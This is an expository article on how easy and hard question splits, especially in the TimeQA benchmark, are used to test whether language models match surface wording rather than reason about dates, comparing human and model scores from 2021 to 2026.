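# Easy and hard question splits as a test of surface pattern matching in language models

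## Surface cues and what an easy/hard split is meant to show

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of texts and questions that researchers use to measure how well a computer program answers questions about a text. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, now match or beat people on many of these benchmarks. But researchers cannot tell from a high score alone whether the model combined facts in the text as the question demands, or found a sentence that resembles the question and copied a name from it. Some benchmark designers try to separate the two by sorting their questions into an easy split, where the question repeats expressions from the text that lead straight to the answer, and a hard split, where it does not. When a model scores much lower on the hard split than on the easy one and people score about the same on both, researchers commonly take the model's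 drop as a sign that it was matching wording instead of reasoning.

### Passages, questions and scores

The usual format goes back to the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a collection of 107,785 question-answer pairs built from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each. In one paragraph about the weather, precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". A program receives the paragraph and the question and has to return the answer.

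Two scores are standard. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to an accepted answer, after a simple clean-up that removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let P be the fraction of the words in the program's answer that also occur in the accepted answer, and R the fraction of the words in the accepted answer that the program's answer contains. Then

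F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the program returns "monsoon trough". After the clean-up, the accepted answer has four words and the program found two of them, so P = 1, R = 1/2 and F1 = 2/3. Its exact-match score is 0. If a question has several accepted answers, the program is scored against the one that fits best. Some collections also include questions that the passage does not answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) introduced the second version of SQuAD, in which a program gets full marks on these questions for declining to answer and zero for anything else.

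Exact match and F1 both compare strings of words, so they can mark down a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. For example, "93.5%" fails exact match if the answer key has "93.5". In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) judged 1,288 model answers by hand and checked how well automatic scores tracked their verdicts. The correlation (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best of three language models acting as judge. Exact-match scores therefore tend to understate how often a model is right, but they are still the norm. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part.

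A human baseline is the score of people who answer the same questions under stated conditions. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each test question, treated the second as the human attempt and marked it against the others. People scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Most of the shortfall came from one person highlighting a longer phrase than another, and little of it from real disagreement. The answers came from paid workers with a recommended pace of five questions in two minutes, so the scores reflect that pace and marking scheme and don't establish the limit of what a careful reader can do. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks sampled by Bean and colleagues included a comparison to a human baseline.

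According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best model F1 score on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human baseline, by then put at 91.22, in September 2018. By 2018, researchers were also examining more closely what the questions required.

### How a question can give away its answer

One SQuAD passage describes the theft of e-mails from the film company Sony Pictures, and the question is when hackers got into the e-mail system. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) gave the passage and question to a reading program of the time, which correctly returned "November 2014". They then cut the question down to its first word, "When", and the program gave the same answer. The passage contains only one date, so a program can answer correctly just by matching "when" to a date. Even if there had been more dates,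 a program could have used the words of the full question to find the right sentence.

A surface cue is a feature of the wording, such as a repeated date or phrase, that points to the answer without the reasoning that the question's author wants to test. An invented passage shows how a date can serve as one:

> The Tolby Observatory has had three directors. Ivo Lantz served as director from 1983 to 1994, Maren Holt from 1994 to 2003, and Petra Quill from 2003 to 2011.

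The questions "Who was director of the Tolby Observatory from 1994 to 2003?" and "Who was director of the Tolby Observatory in 1998?" have the same answer, Maren Holt. A reader can answer the first by searching the passage for "from 1994 to 2003", which occurs once, and taking the name just before it. The same kind of search fails for the second because the passage does not contain "1998". The reader has to check which director's term includes that year. Only Holt's does, since it ran from 1994 to 2003.

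The search works even when the dates are meaningless. If "blick" replaces "1994" and "dax" replaces "2003" throughout the passage and the questions, a reader can still find out who was director from blick to dax, but not who was director in 1998, because nonsense words have no order. If the original dates stay but the passage also says "Quill joined the staff in 1998," a search for 1998 leads to the wrong person.

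Lexical overlap is the share of a question's words that also occur in the passage holding the answer. Eight of the eleven words in the question about 1994 to 2003 occur in the passage, compared with four of the nine in the question about 1998. Overlap is only a rough guide to how much the wording helps, because "Director", "Tolby" and "Observatory" occur in both questions and fit all three people equally well. The dates pick out one of them. For multiple-choice tests, *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) uses a variant of overlap, the share of each option's words that also occur in the passage or the question.

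Questions tend to share words with their passages because a writer who has just seen the answer in the text picks up its vocabulary and grammar, as Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) point out in *TyDi QA*. For their own dataset, they asked people to write questions whose answers they had not seen. Rajpurkar and colleagues took the lighter precaution of telling their writers to avoid the paragraph's phrasing and disabling copy and paste. That may work for verbs, which usually have synonyms, but a date such as "1994" can hardly be reworded.

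*A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2021) reports that when a SQuAD question contains a time specifier, the part that fixes the time asked about, such as "in 2007", the specifier usually copies the dating phrase from the passage, so the question doesn't test reasoning about time. In Natural Questions, another well-known collection, fewer than 5% of questions have a time specifier at all. Chen and colleagues wanted questions like "Which team did Lebron James play for in 2007?", where the only evidence in the basketball player's Wikipedia article is the entry "Cleveland Cavaliers (2003–2010)". They therefore built TimeQA, a collection of questions about facts that change over time. Its easy questions use the dates on which a fact starts or stops being true, and its hard questions use times in between.

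A model may rely on a surface cue because the cue takes less training to learn. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) compared two versions of training questions, one that a program could answer by matching words and one that required it to recognise a paraphrase. BERT, a widely used language model of the period, learned the word-matching questions in fewer training steps.

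### What counts as reasoning

For these splits, pattern matching means choosing an answer because the text around it resembles the question's wording. The phrase is often used much more broadly. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) treats as evidence of pattern matching that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and that small formatting changes can shift accuracy considerably. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, goes further and argues that the definitions of reasoning in key papers do not fit how language models work. In his view, a model's reasoning-like output reflects statistical regularities, with no explicit logical mechanism behind it.

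Such broad uses of "pattern matching" make it a poor standard for judging models, partly because people match patterns too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on short everyday situations. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, since it is not on the stove, but people and models both often got this wrong. Overall, people chose correctly 71% of the time, and their errors resembled the models' errors. The researchers also disturbed a model's internal units and found that the resemblance to human answers came more from units that responded to a situation's particular content than from units that responded to its abstract structure. If this is right, "pattern matching" cannot simply mean whatever machines do and people do not.

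Benchmark designers can avoid the dispute by defining "reasoning" more narrowly. Bean and colleagues found that nearly half the definitions in their sample (47.8%) were of contested notions, and they advise designers to state a precise definition in terms of what the test measures. For an easy/hard split, "reasoning" can mean just the operation that the designers built the question to require, which a test can check. In the observatory example, that operation is checking whether 1998 lies between two other years. Even a ten-line program that reads and compares the years would be reasoning in this sense, but a model that finds "1994 to 2003" and copies the nearest name would not.

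### From a gap to a conclusion

The easy-hard gap is accuracy on the easy split minus accuracy on the hard split, for one model or one group of people. A model that scores 80 on the easy questions and 60 on the hard ones has a gap of 20 points.

Rajpurkar and colleagues drew on a similar gap in 2016, using grammar instead of dates. They found a word that appeared in both the question and the sentence containing the answer. They then traced the grammatical links from that word to the question word in the question and to the answer in the sentence, and counted the changes needed to turn one chain of links into the other. "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" and "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak" need no changes; another of their pairs needs six. The accuracy of their simple statistical model, which had an overall F1 of 51.0, fell as the count rose, while human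 accuracy stayed level. They suggested that the size of such a fall could help show whether a model "is generalizing in the right way".

Applied to two splits, the argument rests on three assumptions:

1. The easy and hard splits differ only in the surface cue.
2. A reader who performs the intended operation scores about the same on both.
3. If a model falls further than such a reader, the extra fall shows that it relied on the cue.

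Here, a model "relied" on a cue if it got some easy questions right that it would have missed without the cue. The argument depends heavily on a human baseline for each split because people are the best available example of readers who perform the operation.

A little algebra makes the logic explicit. Suppose a reader performs the operation correctly on a fraction r of the questions, the same fraction in both splits. On the remaining questions the reader falls back on the wording. In the easy split this gives the right answer with probability c, thanks to the cue; in the hard split it gives the right answer with probability g, which is no better than a guess. Then

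easy accuracy = r + (1 − r)c

hard accuracy = r + (1 − r)g

easy-hard gap = (1 − r)(c − g).

Suppose c = 0.75 and g = 0.25. A model that performs the operation on 40% of questions scores 85% on the easy split and 55% on the hard one, a gap of 30 points. A person who performs it on 95% of questions has a gap of 2.5 points. A weak model that cannot exploit the cue (so that c equals g) does badly on both splits and has no gap. A single overall score would not show that its problem differs from that of the model with the 30-point gap.

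The gap is large only if r is well below 1 and c is well above g, meaning that the model often fails to perform the operation and the cue often leads it to the right answer anyway. This calculation uses the same r for both splits, which assumes that they differ only in the cue. That is a strong assumption, since hard questions may be harder for other reasons too.

A large gap can also support a claim about the test. Sugawara and colleagues took one as a warning that a dataset might contain too many questions that simple matching can solve, and so might measure complex reasoning poorly. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that models' scores on TimeQA fell far more than people's between the easy questions and the hard ones, and took this as evidence that the models could not reason robustly about time. *AdapTime* (2026), which tests a newer method on TimeQA, still uses the division. It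 describes the easy questions as answerable from time expressions stated explicitly in the document and the hard ones as requiring additional reasoning.

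## How TimeQA separates easy questions from hard ones

To build TimeQA, Chen and colleagues took facts with start and end dates from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and paid people to check them against Wikipedia pages. A program then filled in question templates and labeled each question easy or hard, without human ratings, by comparing the date in the question with the dates in the checked fact.

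### From Wikidata to checked facts

Wikidata stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (LeBron James, plays for, Cleveland Cavaliers), and many triples carry dates. Chen and colleagues collected triples with a start date, an end date or a single point in time, and grouped those with the same subject and relation into timelines. Each timeline consists of segments, each with its own object and boundaries, the dates when the fact starts and stops being true. The invented Tolby Observatory would have one timeline with three segments: Ivo Lantz (1983 to 1994), Maren Holt (1994 to 2003) and Petra Quill (2003 to 2011).

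The researchers dropped facts whose objects are numbers, such as the population of Denver, because Wikipedia's running text rarely contains them. About 150,000 timelines remained.

The program then searched for each segment on the subject's Wikipedia page. It counted a segment as found if the page linked to the object, contained its exact name, or contained text that was close enough to the name on a standard measure of word similarity. It marked all other segments unanswerable. Chen and colleagues discarded timelines in which more than half the segments were unanswerable. They also kept fewer examples of the most common relations, such as which team an athlete plays for, which left about 5,500 timelines.

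This matching looked only for names, so a segment could pass even if the page gave no dates for it. Wikidata could also be wrong, and the page could refer to the object by a name that the program missed. To catch such errors, Chen and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw the page with names and dates highlighted. They could correct an object, mark a segment unanswerable, or supply an object for a segment that the program had wrongly marked unanswerable. A second person checked two tasks from each worker's batch and rejected the whole batch if those tasks failed.

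The workers revised about 41.6% of the segments, so automatic matching alone would have given unreliable answers. After final filtering, the collection had 5,060 timelines with an average of four segments each. About 80% of the segments have exactly one object, 7% have several and 12% are unanswerable.

The guidelines for judging dates matter for the easy/hard split because a segment could pass even if the page never stated its exact dates. Workers were to accept a segment's dates if the page stated both of them, gave a longer period that contained them, or gave them less precisely ("2018" for June 2018), or if a reader could work them out from a phrase like "after two years".

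### The dividing rule

For each relation, Chen and colleagues wrote two to five templates with gaps for the subject and the time specifier. The program filled the time gap with one of four types of expression: "in", "between", "before" or "after". Two of the resulting questions are "Which team did the player Rivaldo belong to from 1996 to 1997?" and "Which team did the player Michael Rankine belong to before Feb 2002?"

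A question is easy if its time specifier exactly matches the boundaries of a segment, and hard if the specifier falls elsewhere on the timeline. To make a hard "in" question, the program picks a random date inside a segment. For example, it might produce "in July 1776" from a segment that runs from June 1775 to June 1778.

The reasoning behind the rule is that a page is more likely to mention the dates when something began or ended than an arbitrary date in between, so searching for the question's dates should succeed more often on easy questions.

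The procedure yielded 20,326 easy questions and 20,846 hard ones, about four of each per timeline. Each version has a training set, a development set for choosing between model variants, and a test set for the final score. The test sets have 2,997 easy and 3,078 hard questions.

### One timeline in every form

The observatory's timeline can supply every type of question. Each one below begins "Who was director of the Tolby Observatory".

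| Split and form | Time specifier | What the reader has to compare | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, interval | from 1994 to 2003 | Which term has exactly these boundaries? | Maren Holt |
| Hard, "in" | in 1998 | Which term includes 1998? | Maren Holt |
| Hard, "between" | between 1996 and 1999 | Which term covers this period? | Maren Holt |
| Hard, "before" | before 1985 | Who had taken office by then? | Ivo Lantz |
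| Hard, "after" | after 2009 | Who was still in office, or came later? | Petra Quill |

A reader who works from the facts takes the same four steps whether the question is easy or hard: find the sentences about the directors, work out when each term started and ended, compare those dates with the question, and pick the person who fits. On the easy question, a reader can skip the middle two steps by searching for the dates.

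On TimeQA's real Wikipedia pages, which average more than 1,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), the first two steps can take most of the effort. *Fusing Temporal Graphs into Transformers for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Su, Howard and colleagues, 2023) quotes the hard question "What position did Roland Burris take in May 1989?" According to the relevant passage, Burris was elected Illinois Comptroller in 1978 and served until he became Illinois Attorney General in 1990. The reader has to understand "until" as the end of the first job, place May 1989 between 1978 and 1990, and choose Comptroller. One of the models tested in the paper answered Attorney General, the job with the closer date.

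Sometimes the page gives no end date. Chen and colleagues describe a player who joins one team in 2017 and signs for another in 2019. The reader has to know that a player normally belongs to one team at a time and infer that the first spell ended in 2019.

The comparison itself is simple enough for a few lines of code. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAIR*, built a system that uses a language model to interpret difficult questions but leaves most of the comparing and selecting to ordinary code. For an "in" question about time t, the code picks the term with start s and end e such that s ≤ t ≤ e. For a question about the period from a to b, it measures how long each term overlaps with that period:

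overlap = max(0, min(e, b) − max(s, a)).

It then picks the term with the largest overlap. For "between 1996 and 1999", Holt's overlap is min(2003, 1999) − max(1994, 1996) = 3 years. Lantz had left by then and Quill had not yet started, so their overlaps are zero.

"Before" and "after" are more ambiguous. Lantz and Holt were both directors before 1998, but the code written by Dai and colleagues would choose Lantz, because it looks for the latest term that had already ended. It would find nobody for "before 1985", and the system would have to fall back on a language model. An example question from Su and colleagues fits a looser reading better. It asks which position the politician Knox Cunningham held before April 1956, and the accepted answer is the parliamentary seat he had won in 1955. A model can compare the dates correctly and still be marked wrong because it interpreted "before" differently.

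Questions about boundary dates have a similar problem. "Who was director in 1994?" has two answers because Lantz left and Holt took over that year. Dai and colleagues' code counts the first and last dates as part of a term, so by default it treats such a question as ambiguous.

### The dates in the record and the words on the page

TimeQA labels questions easy or hard using only the dates in the checked timeline, not the text of the page. The page may therefore lack the dates in a question labeled "easy," even though the label implies that it contains them.

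The question about Rivaldo is one of the easy ones, but the sentence that answers it places his move to Deportivo La Coruña after the Olympics without giving a year. Another easy question that Su and colleagues quote asks who operated the locomotive *Lion* from 1838 to 1845. The quoted passage mentions that the Liverpool & Manchester Railway ordered the engine in October 1837 and that another company absorbed the railway in 1845. It doesn't contain "1838", so the reader has to work out that the railway ran the engine between those dates. Chen and colleagues themselves found the question's date on the page for only about two-thirds of the easy questions they checked.

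The prediction can also fail for hard questions, because a page may contain a mid-segment date for an unrelated reason. If the Tolby page included the opening of a new telescope in 1998, the question about 1998 would still be hard by the rule, even though its date would appear in the text.

Later papers often describe this prediction as if it were the rule. *Question Answering as Programming for Solving Time-Sensitive Questions* (2023) makes the strongest claim, describing the times in the hard split as implicit and impossible to retrieve by keyword search. The construction does not guarantee that, as the telescope example shows. Su and colleagues write that easy questions "typically" include times that the document mentions, but they do not qualify their description of the hard questions in the same way.

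*When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts explicit expressions, such as one specific time, with implicit or abstract ones, such as "early 1980s". This would wrongly class "in May 1989" as easy. That date is specific, and it is hard only because it falls partway through someone's time in a job. Dai and colleagues stay closest to the original description by distinguishing intervals that line up with a fact's boundaries from intervals that do not.

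Chu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed alternative in *MTGER*. They call a question explicit if its dates appear in the document, and implicit if the dates do not appear, if the time is vague ("the 1990s"), or if the reader needs general knowledge, such as when World War II took place. They describe the easy split as having only explicit questions, and the hard split as having mostly implicit ones and "a few explicit questions". Those few are all interval questions and make up 7.37% of the hard training set, or about 1,080 questions.

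That remark need not contradict the original rule, because an interval can miss a segment's boundaries and still consist of dates that the page mentions. The phrase "only explicit questions" is harder to reconcile with the easy question about *Lion*, or with the one-third of easy questions whose dates Chen and colleagues could not find on the page. To measure how much it helps a model when the page repeats a question's date, a researcher would do better to search each page for the date and sort the questions again than to rely on the published labels.

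### Other differences between the two splits

The two splits should differ only in the surface cue, and in several other respects they do match. Each test set covers 749 entities and 50 relations and has 2,613 answerable questions, and the average page length is nearly the same in both. But the forms of the questions differ considerably. Chu and colleagues counted the forms in the training sets, and Dai and colleagues counted them in the hard test set.

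| Form of question | Easy training set | Hard training set | Hard test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 92.4% | 46.2% | 1,285 (41.7%) |
| Single time ("in") | 7.6% | 37.8% | 1,411 (45.8%) |
| "Before" a date | none | 8.3% | 248 (8.1%) |
| "After" a date | none | 7.8% | 134 (4.4%) |

Dai and colleagues classify all 1,285 intervals in the hard test set as non-exact, meaning their endpoints do not match a segment's boundaries. The 46.2% for the hard training set is the sum of the 7.37% that Chu and colleagues call explicit and the 38.79% they call implicit.

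An easy question nearly always contains two dates, while 58% of the hard test questions contain only one. About one in eight hard test questions uses "before" or "after", which do not appear in the easy split. If a model does badly on these questions, the cause may be the missing date or the ambiguity of "before".

Easy questions generally give a time interval as "from" one date "to" another, while hard questions use "between" one date "and" another. Of the twelve easy questions that Su and colleagues print in their error analysis, eleven use "from ... to" and one uses "in". One of the hard questions that Chu and colleagues print is about which school Jay Rockefeller attended "between Oct 1966 and Dec 1967". Dai and colleagues draw the same contrast, and their system depends on it. When a question uses "from", the code looks for a segment with exactly those boundaries, and when it uses "between",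 the code looks for the segment with the largest overlap.

These are small samples, and the wording is not part of the definition. Su and colleagues illustrate the hard split with two questions about George Washington, one using "between" and the other "from". But in the templates, the two phrases appear to correspond closely to the split, so a model trained on both versions could learn to tell an easy interval from a hard one by the preposition, without looking at the page.

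The phrases also differ slightly in meaning. "Who was director from 1994 to 2003?" suggests one person who held the job for the whole period, whereas "between 1994 and 2003" could cover anyone who held it at some point. A cleaner comparison would keep the phrase and change only the dates, for example from "from 1994 to 2003" to "from 1996 to 1999".

Easy and hard questions also differ in how they give dates. Nine of the twelve easy questions printed by Su and colleagues give only years, while nearly all the hard questions that they and Chu and colleagues quote from the dataset name a month, as in "Feb 1985" or "Dec 1955". This follows from picking random dates inside a segment. A month adds a small step, since the reader has to fit it into a span that the page may give only in years. It also makes an exact match with the page less likely, whether or not the date falls on a boundary.

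Without a language model, the fixed rules in Dai and colleagues' system can process about 77% of the easy questions but only about 28% of the hard ones. This gap gives some idea of how much the wording differs overall between the two sets.

### Questions without an answer

As in SQuAD 2.0, some TimeQA questions have no answer on the page. There are 384 of these among the 2,997 easy test questions (12.8%) and 465 among the 3,078 hard ones (15.1%). Both test sets have 2,613 answerable questions, so the 81 extra questions in the hard set are all unanswerable. The training sets show the same pattern, with 1,776 unanswerable questions in the easy set and 2,149 in the hard one.

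Chen and colleagues made these questions from segments that the workers could not date from the page. Su and colleagues quote one that asks who employed the historian Thomas Robert Shannon Broughton before June 1926. The sentence they show with it mentions that he taught at Amherst College and Bryn Mawr College but gives dates only for Bryn Mawr, from 1928 to 1965, so it does not support the tempting guess of Amherst.

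Zhou and colleagues give the example of a question about who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She had divorced in 1965, and the correct response is that there is no answer, but the language model GPT-4o named a husband. The question has the "from ... to" form typical of the easy split, but answering it correctly requires checking the dates and rejecting even the best-fitting name, rather than finding a date and copying the name beside it.

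### The paraphrased questions

To find out whether questions built from templates are easier or harder than questions people would write themselves, Chen and colleagues asked workers to rewrite a sample with a balanced mix of relations, making the questions more natural and varied but still unambiguous. The rewritten questions form a training set based on 320 timelines and a test set based on 257. Chu and colleagues list 1,171 training questions and 989 test questions for each of the two splits. Su and colleagues give 1,171 for the test sets too, and all their other test set figures match those for the training sets, which looks like a copying error.

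Workers mainly changed how a question refers to people, organisations and relations. For example, "belong to" might become "play for", or a full name might be shortened. The rewritten question shares fewer words with the page, and it tests whether a model has only learned the templates' phrasing. But whether a question counts as easy or hard depends on its time specifier. If a worker rewrites everything in an easy question except "from 1994 to 2003", a program can still search the page for those dates.

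## Human and model scores on TimeQA from 2021 to 2026

Chen and colleagues published the first scores with the dataset in 2021. By exact match, their best model answered 60.5% of the easy test questions and 46.8% of the hard ones correctly, a gap of 13.7 points. Paid online workers who answered from the same passages scored 89.0% and 87.0%, a gap of 2.0 points. Later models score much higher, but the studies gave them different texts and marked the answers differently, so their results do not form a single trend.

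### The 2021 results

Chen and colleagues tested two models that can handle long pages. BigBird reads the question and the page as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. To save computation, it compares each token only with its neighbours and a few randomly chosen blocks of text. It then marks where the answer starts and ends. FiD splits the page into short passages, processes each one with the question, and writes an answer based on all of them. BigBird's accuracy dropped quickly on pages of more than 5,000 tokens while FiD's stayed about level, which explains part of FiD's lead.

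The researchers also varied the training. Some copies of each model learned from TimeQA alone, some from a large general collection alone (Natural Questions or TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions), and some from a general collection first and TimeQA afterwards. These are the exact-match scores on the test sets, averaged over three runs:

| Training | BigBird, easy / hard | Gap | FiD, easy / hard | Gap |
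|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA only | 16.3 / 11.9 | 4.4 | 15.7 / 10.3 | 5.4 |
| Natural Questions only | 28.6 / 25.5 | 3.1 | 23.3 / 16.0 | 7.3 |
| TriviaQA only | 33.7 / 27.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 / 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Natural Questions, then TimeQA | 51.2 / 42.4 | 8.8 | 60.5 / 46.8 | 13.7 |
| TriviaQA, then TimeQA | 50.8 / 40.4 | 10.4 | 57.5 / 46.2 | 11.3 |

All ten gaps are larger than the workers' 2.0 points.

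When Chen and colleagues included TimeQA in the training data, they trained and tested models separately on each split. One copy of FiD was trained and tested on easy questions and scored 60.5, and another was trained and tested on hard questions and scored 46.8. The lower score is therefore not a failure to carry a skill over from easy questions to hard ones. The second copy was trained on 14,681 hard questions and still missed more than half of the test. However, the 13.7-point gap is between two differently trained copies, while the argument that such a gap reveals reliance on surface cues is about a single model answering both kinds of question.

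The copies trained only on Natural Questions fit that argument better, because the same copy answered both splits. Their gaps between the splits were smaller, at 3.1 points for BigBird and 7.3 for FiD. Further training on TimeQA raised BigBird's score by 22.6 points on the easy questions and 16.9 on the hard ones, and FiD's by 37.2 and 30.8. Scores would be expected to rise more on the easy questions, as they did, if the models were learning to search the page for the question's dates. But a model that gets only a quarter of the questions right has little room to show a gap.

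Zhou and colleagues later ran the missing test by training one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on each split and testing both copies on both splits. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The copy trained on easy questions scored 42.74 on the easy test and 29.84 on the hard one, a gap of 12.9 points. The copy trained on hard questions scored 27.88 on the easy test and 26.67 on the hard one, a gap of 1.2 points.

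That pattern would arise if the easy questions taught the model a date search that the hard questions could not. However, the copy trained on easy questions also did slightly better on the hard test, so it must have learned something more generally useful as well. It also had a head start, because before the reinforcement learning the researchers had trained their models on worked solutions, and they had 2,119 for the easy questions and 1,045 for the hard ones.

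### What a date on the page was worth

Chen and colleagues tested the cue more directly in their error analysis. About two-thirds of the easy questions they checked had their date on the page. FiD answered just over 64% of these correctly, but only 49% of the other easy questions. It scored 45.3% on the hard development questions, so easy questions without their date on the page were almost as difficult for it as hard ones.

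The 15-point difference is better evidence of a surface cue than the easy-hard gap, because it arises within one split and for one trained copy of the model. It is not conclusive, because a page that leaves out a date may also describe the fact more vaguely, which would make the question harder for any reader, and Chen and colleagues report no human scores for the two groups of questions.

Differences between relations support the same conclusion. FiD and BigBird did much better on questions about what someone was director of, which had only 30 examples, than on questions about positions held, which had more than 500 training examples. Chen and colleagues attribute this to pages being more likely to state dates explicitly for directors.

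They also checked whether the best models gave consistent answers. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and randomly changed the date three times, staying within the period for which the answer is the same. In the observatory example, they would ask about 1996, 1999 and 2001 instead of 1998. Only 66% of the predictions stayed the same. A model that had worked out the start and end of Maren Holt's term and compared them with the date in the question would have no reason to change its answer, so the models must have reached at least some of their correct answers in another way.

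Rewording the rest of the question barely affected the gap. BigBird, trained on Natural Questions and then on TimeQA's template questions, scored 45.5 on the easy paraphrased questions and 36.5 on the hard ones. Both scores were about 6 points lower than on the template questions, and the gap was 9.0 points, compared with 8.8 on the template questions. BigBird trained only on Natural Questions scored 26.1 on the easy paraphrased questions and 21.3 on the hard ones. Adding paraphrased questions to the TimeQA training raised BigBird's hard score from 36.5 to 38.8.

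Since the paraphrases leave the dates mostly unchanged, familiar wording in the rest of the question seems to have helped equally on both splits, and the difference between the splits seems to depend on the dates. The comparison is a little rough because the paraphrased sample has a different mix of relations from the full test.

### GPT-4 and its successors

*AdapTime* lists GPT-4's scores as 71.6 on the easy questions and 54.6 on the hard ones. These scores come from *Large Language Models Can Learn Temporal Reasoning*, in which Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2024) tested a November 2023 version of the model on 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each split. They gave it the article text and a worked example.

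The original table gives GPT-4 an exact-match score of 57.1 and an F1 of 54.6 on the hard questions. This must be an error, because an answer that matches exactly has an F1 of 1 and no answer has an F1 below 0, so F1 can't be lower than exact match. The row for the older GPT-3.5 has the same error, with 51.2 and 50.6. *AdapTime* lists GPT-4's two scores the other way round, which is probably how they were meant. GPT-4's exact-match gap between easy and hard questions is then 17.0 points, or 14.5 if 57.1 is correct. Either way, GPT-4 did better than FiD on both splits, and its gap was at least as large.

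Some much smaller models with special training scored almost as well on the hard questions as on the easy ones, though they still missed more than a third of each. Xiong and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, to turn the article into a timeline before answering. It scored 66.4 on the easy questions, behind GPT-4, and 63.1 on the hard ones, well ahead of it. They also reprint scores for versions of T5, the older Google model on which FiD is based, after training on question answering. T5-base scored 60.0 and 55.6, which almost matches FiD on the easy questions and is 9 points higher on the hard ones. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor *AdapTime*, which reprints the same figures, specifies what text T5 received or whether it trained on the two splits separately, so the reason for its higher hard score is unclear.

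The strongest model tested in *AdapTime* was the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model. It scored 80.8 on the easy questions and 68.8 on the hard ones when the prompt contained examples. With a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, it scored 85.3 and 75.6, which is 3.7 and 11.4 points below Chen and colleagues' workers.

Two studies from 2026 report very different scores. Zhou and colleagues report scores of 44.14 and 37.12 for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Dai and colleagues list hard scores between 64 and 84 for three systems, each combined with several small models. Their own system, STAIR, leaves most date comparisons to code. In TISER (2025), the language model drafts a timeline and revises it, and in NeSTR (2026), the model rewrites the facts in symbols, draws inferences and corrects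 them. Dai and colleagues took the scores for TISER and NeSTR from earlier work.

The table lists the main results and the conditions for each. The last column gives F1, except for Zhou and colleagues' results, which use ROUGE-1, a similar measure.

| Model and study | Text supplied | Prompt or training | Questions per split | Exact match, easy / hard | Partial credit, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
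| People, Chen and colleagues | Wikipedia passage | Give the answer from the text | Test-set questions | 89.0 / 87.0 | 93.3 / 91.1 |
| FiD, Chen and colleagues | Wikipedia page | Natural Questions, then training on the same split | About 3,000 | 60.5 / 46.8 | 67.9 / 54.6 |
| GPT-4, Xiong and colleagues | Article text | Worked example, direct answer | 1,000 | 71.6 / 54.6 | 74.2 / 57.1 |
| GPT-4, Xiong and colleagues | Article text | Worked example, chain of thought | 1,000 | 66.2 / 61.8 | 69.3 / 63.6 |
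| DeepSeek-V3, *AdapTime* | Article text, perhaps with answer options | Examples in the prompt | 1,000 | 80.8 / 68.8 | 82.9 / 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, *AdapTime* | Article text, perhaps with answer options | Chain of thought | 1,000 | 85.3 / 75.6 | 86.7 / 77.0 |
| GPT-4o, Zhou and colleagues | Wikipedia page | No examples, answer without explanation | 2,866 (easy) | 39.95 / 29.95 | 56.0 / 49.4 |
| o4-mini, Zhou and colleagues | Wikipedia page | No examples, think step by step | 2,866 (easy) | 44.14 / 37.12 | 63.4 / 53.1 |
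| GPT-4o-mini with NeSTR, Dai and colleagues | Short context, apparently under 550 tokens | Symbolic facts, inference, correction | Full test sets | 93.7 / 81.7 | 96.4 / 85.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini with STAIR, Dai and colleagues | Same as for NeSTR | Code first, model where the code fails | Full test sets | 96.57 / 83.97 | 97.02 / 86.24 |

With 1,000 questions per split, each gap between easy and hard scores has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points, so small differences between the gaps in these rows mean little.

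The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and many were small even then. Frontier models of late 2026 may therefore score higher on the same questions.

### Why one model can score 9 or 85

Differences between models do not explain most of the variation in scores between studies. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 8.90 on the easy questions in Zhou and colleagues' test and 85.10 with NeSTR. GPT-3.5 scored 30.18 in Zhou and colleagues' test and 64.0 in Xiong and colleagues'. GPT-4o scored less than half as much in one study as the smaller GPT-4o-mini did in another.

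Much of this comes from the text the model had to read. Dai and colleagues measured NeSTR's input at 548 tokens per easy question and 544 per hard one, presumably including the instructions. Most whole TimeQA pages would not fit in an input of that length, since they average more than 1,800 tokens. Dai and colleagues also ran STAIR on the same contexts, and they say its parser can read records written as lines with a start date, an end date, a subject, a relation and an object. If the contexts consisted of such lines, someone had already found and dated the relevant facts, and the model only had to compare the dates with the question.

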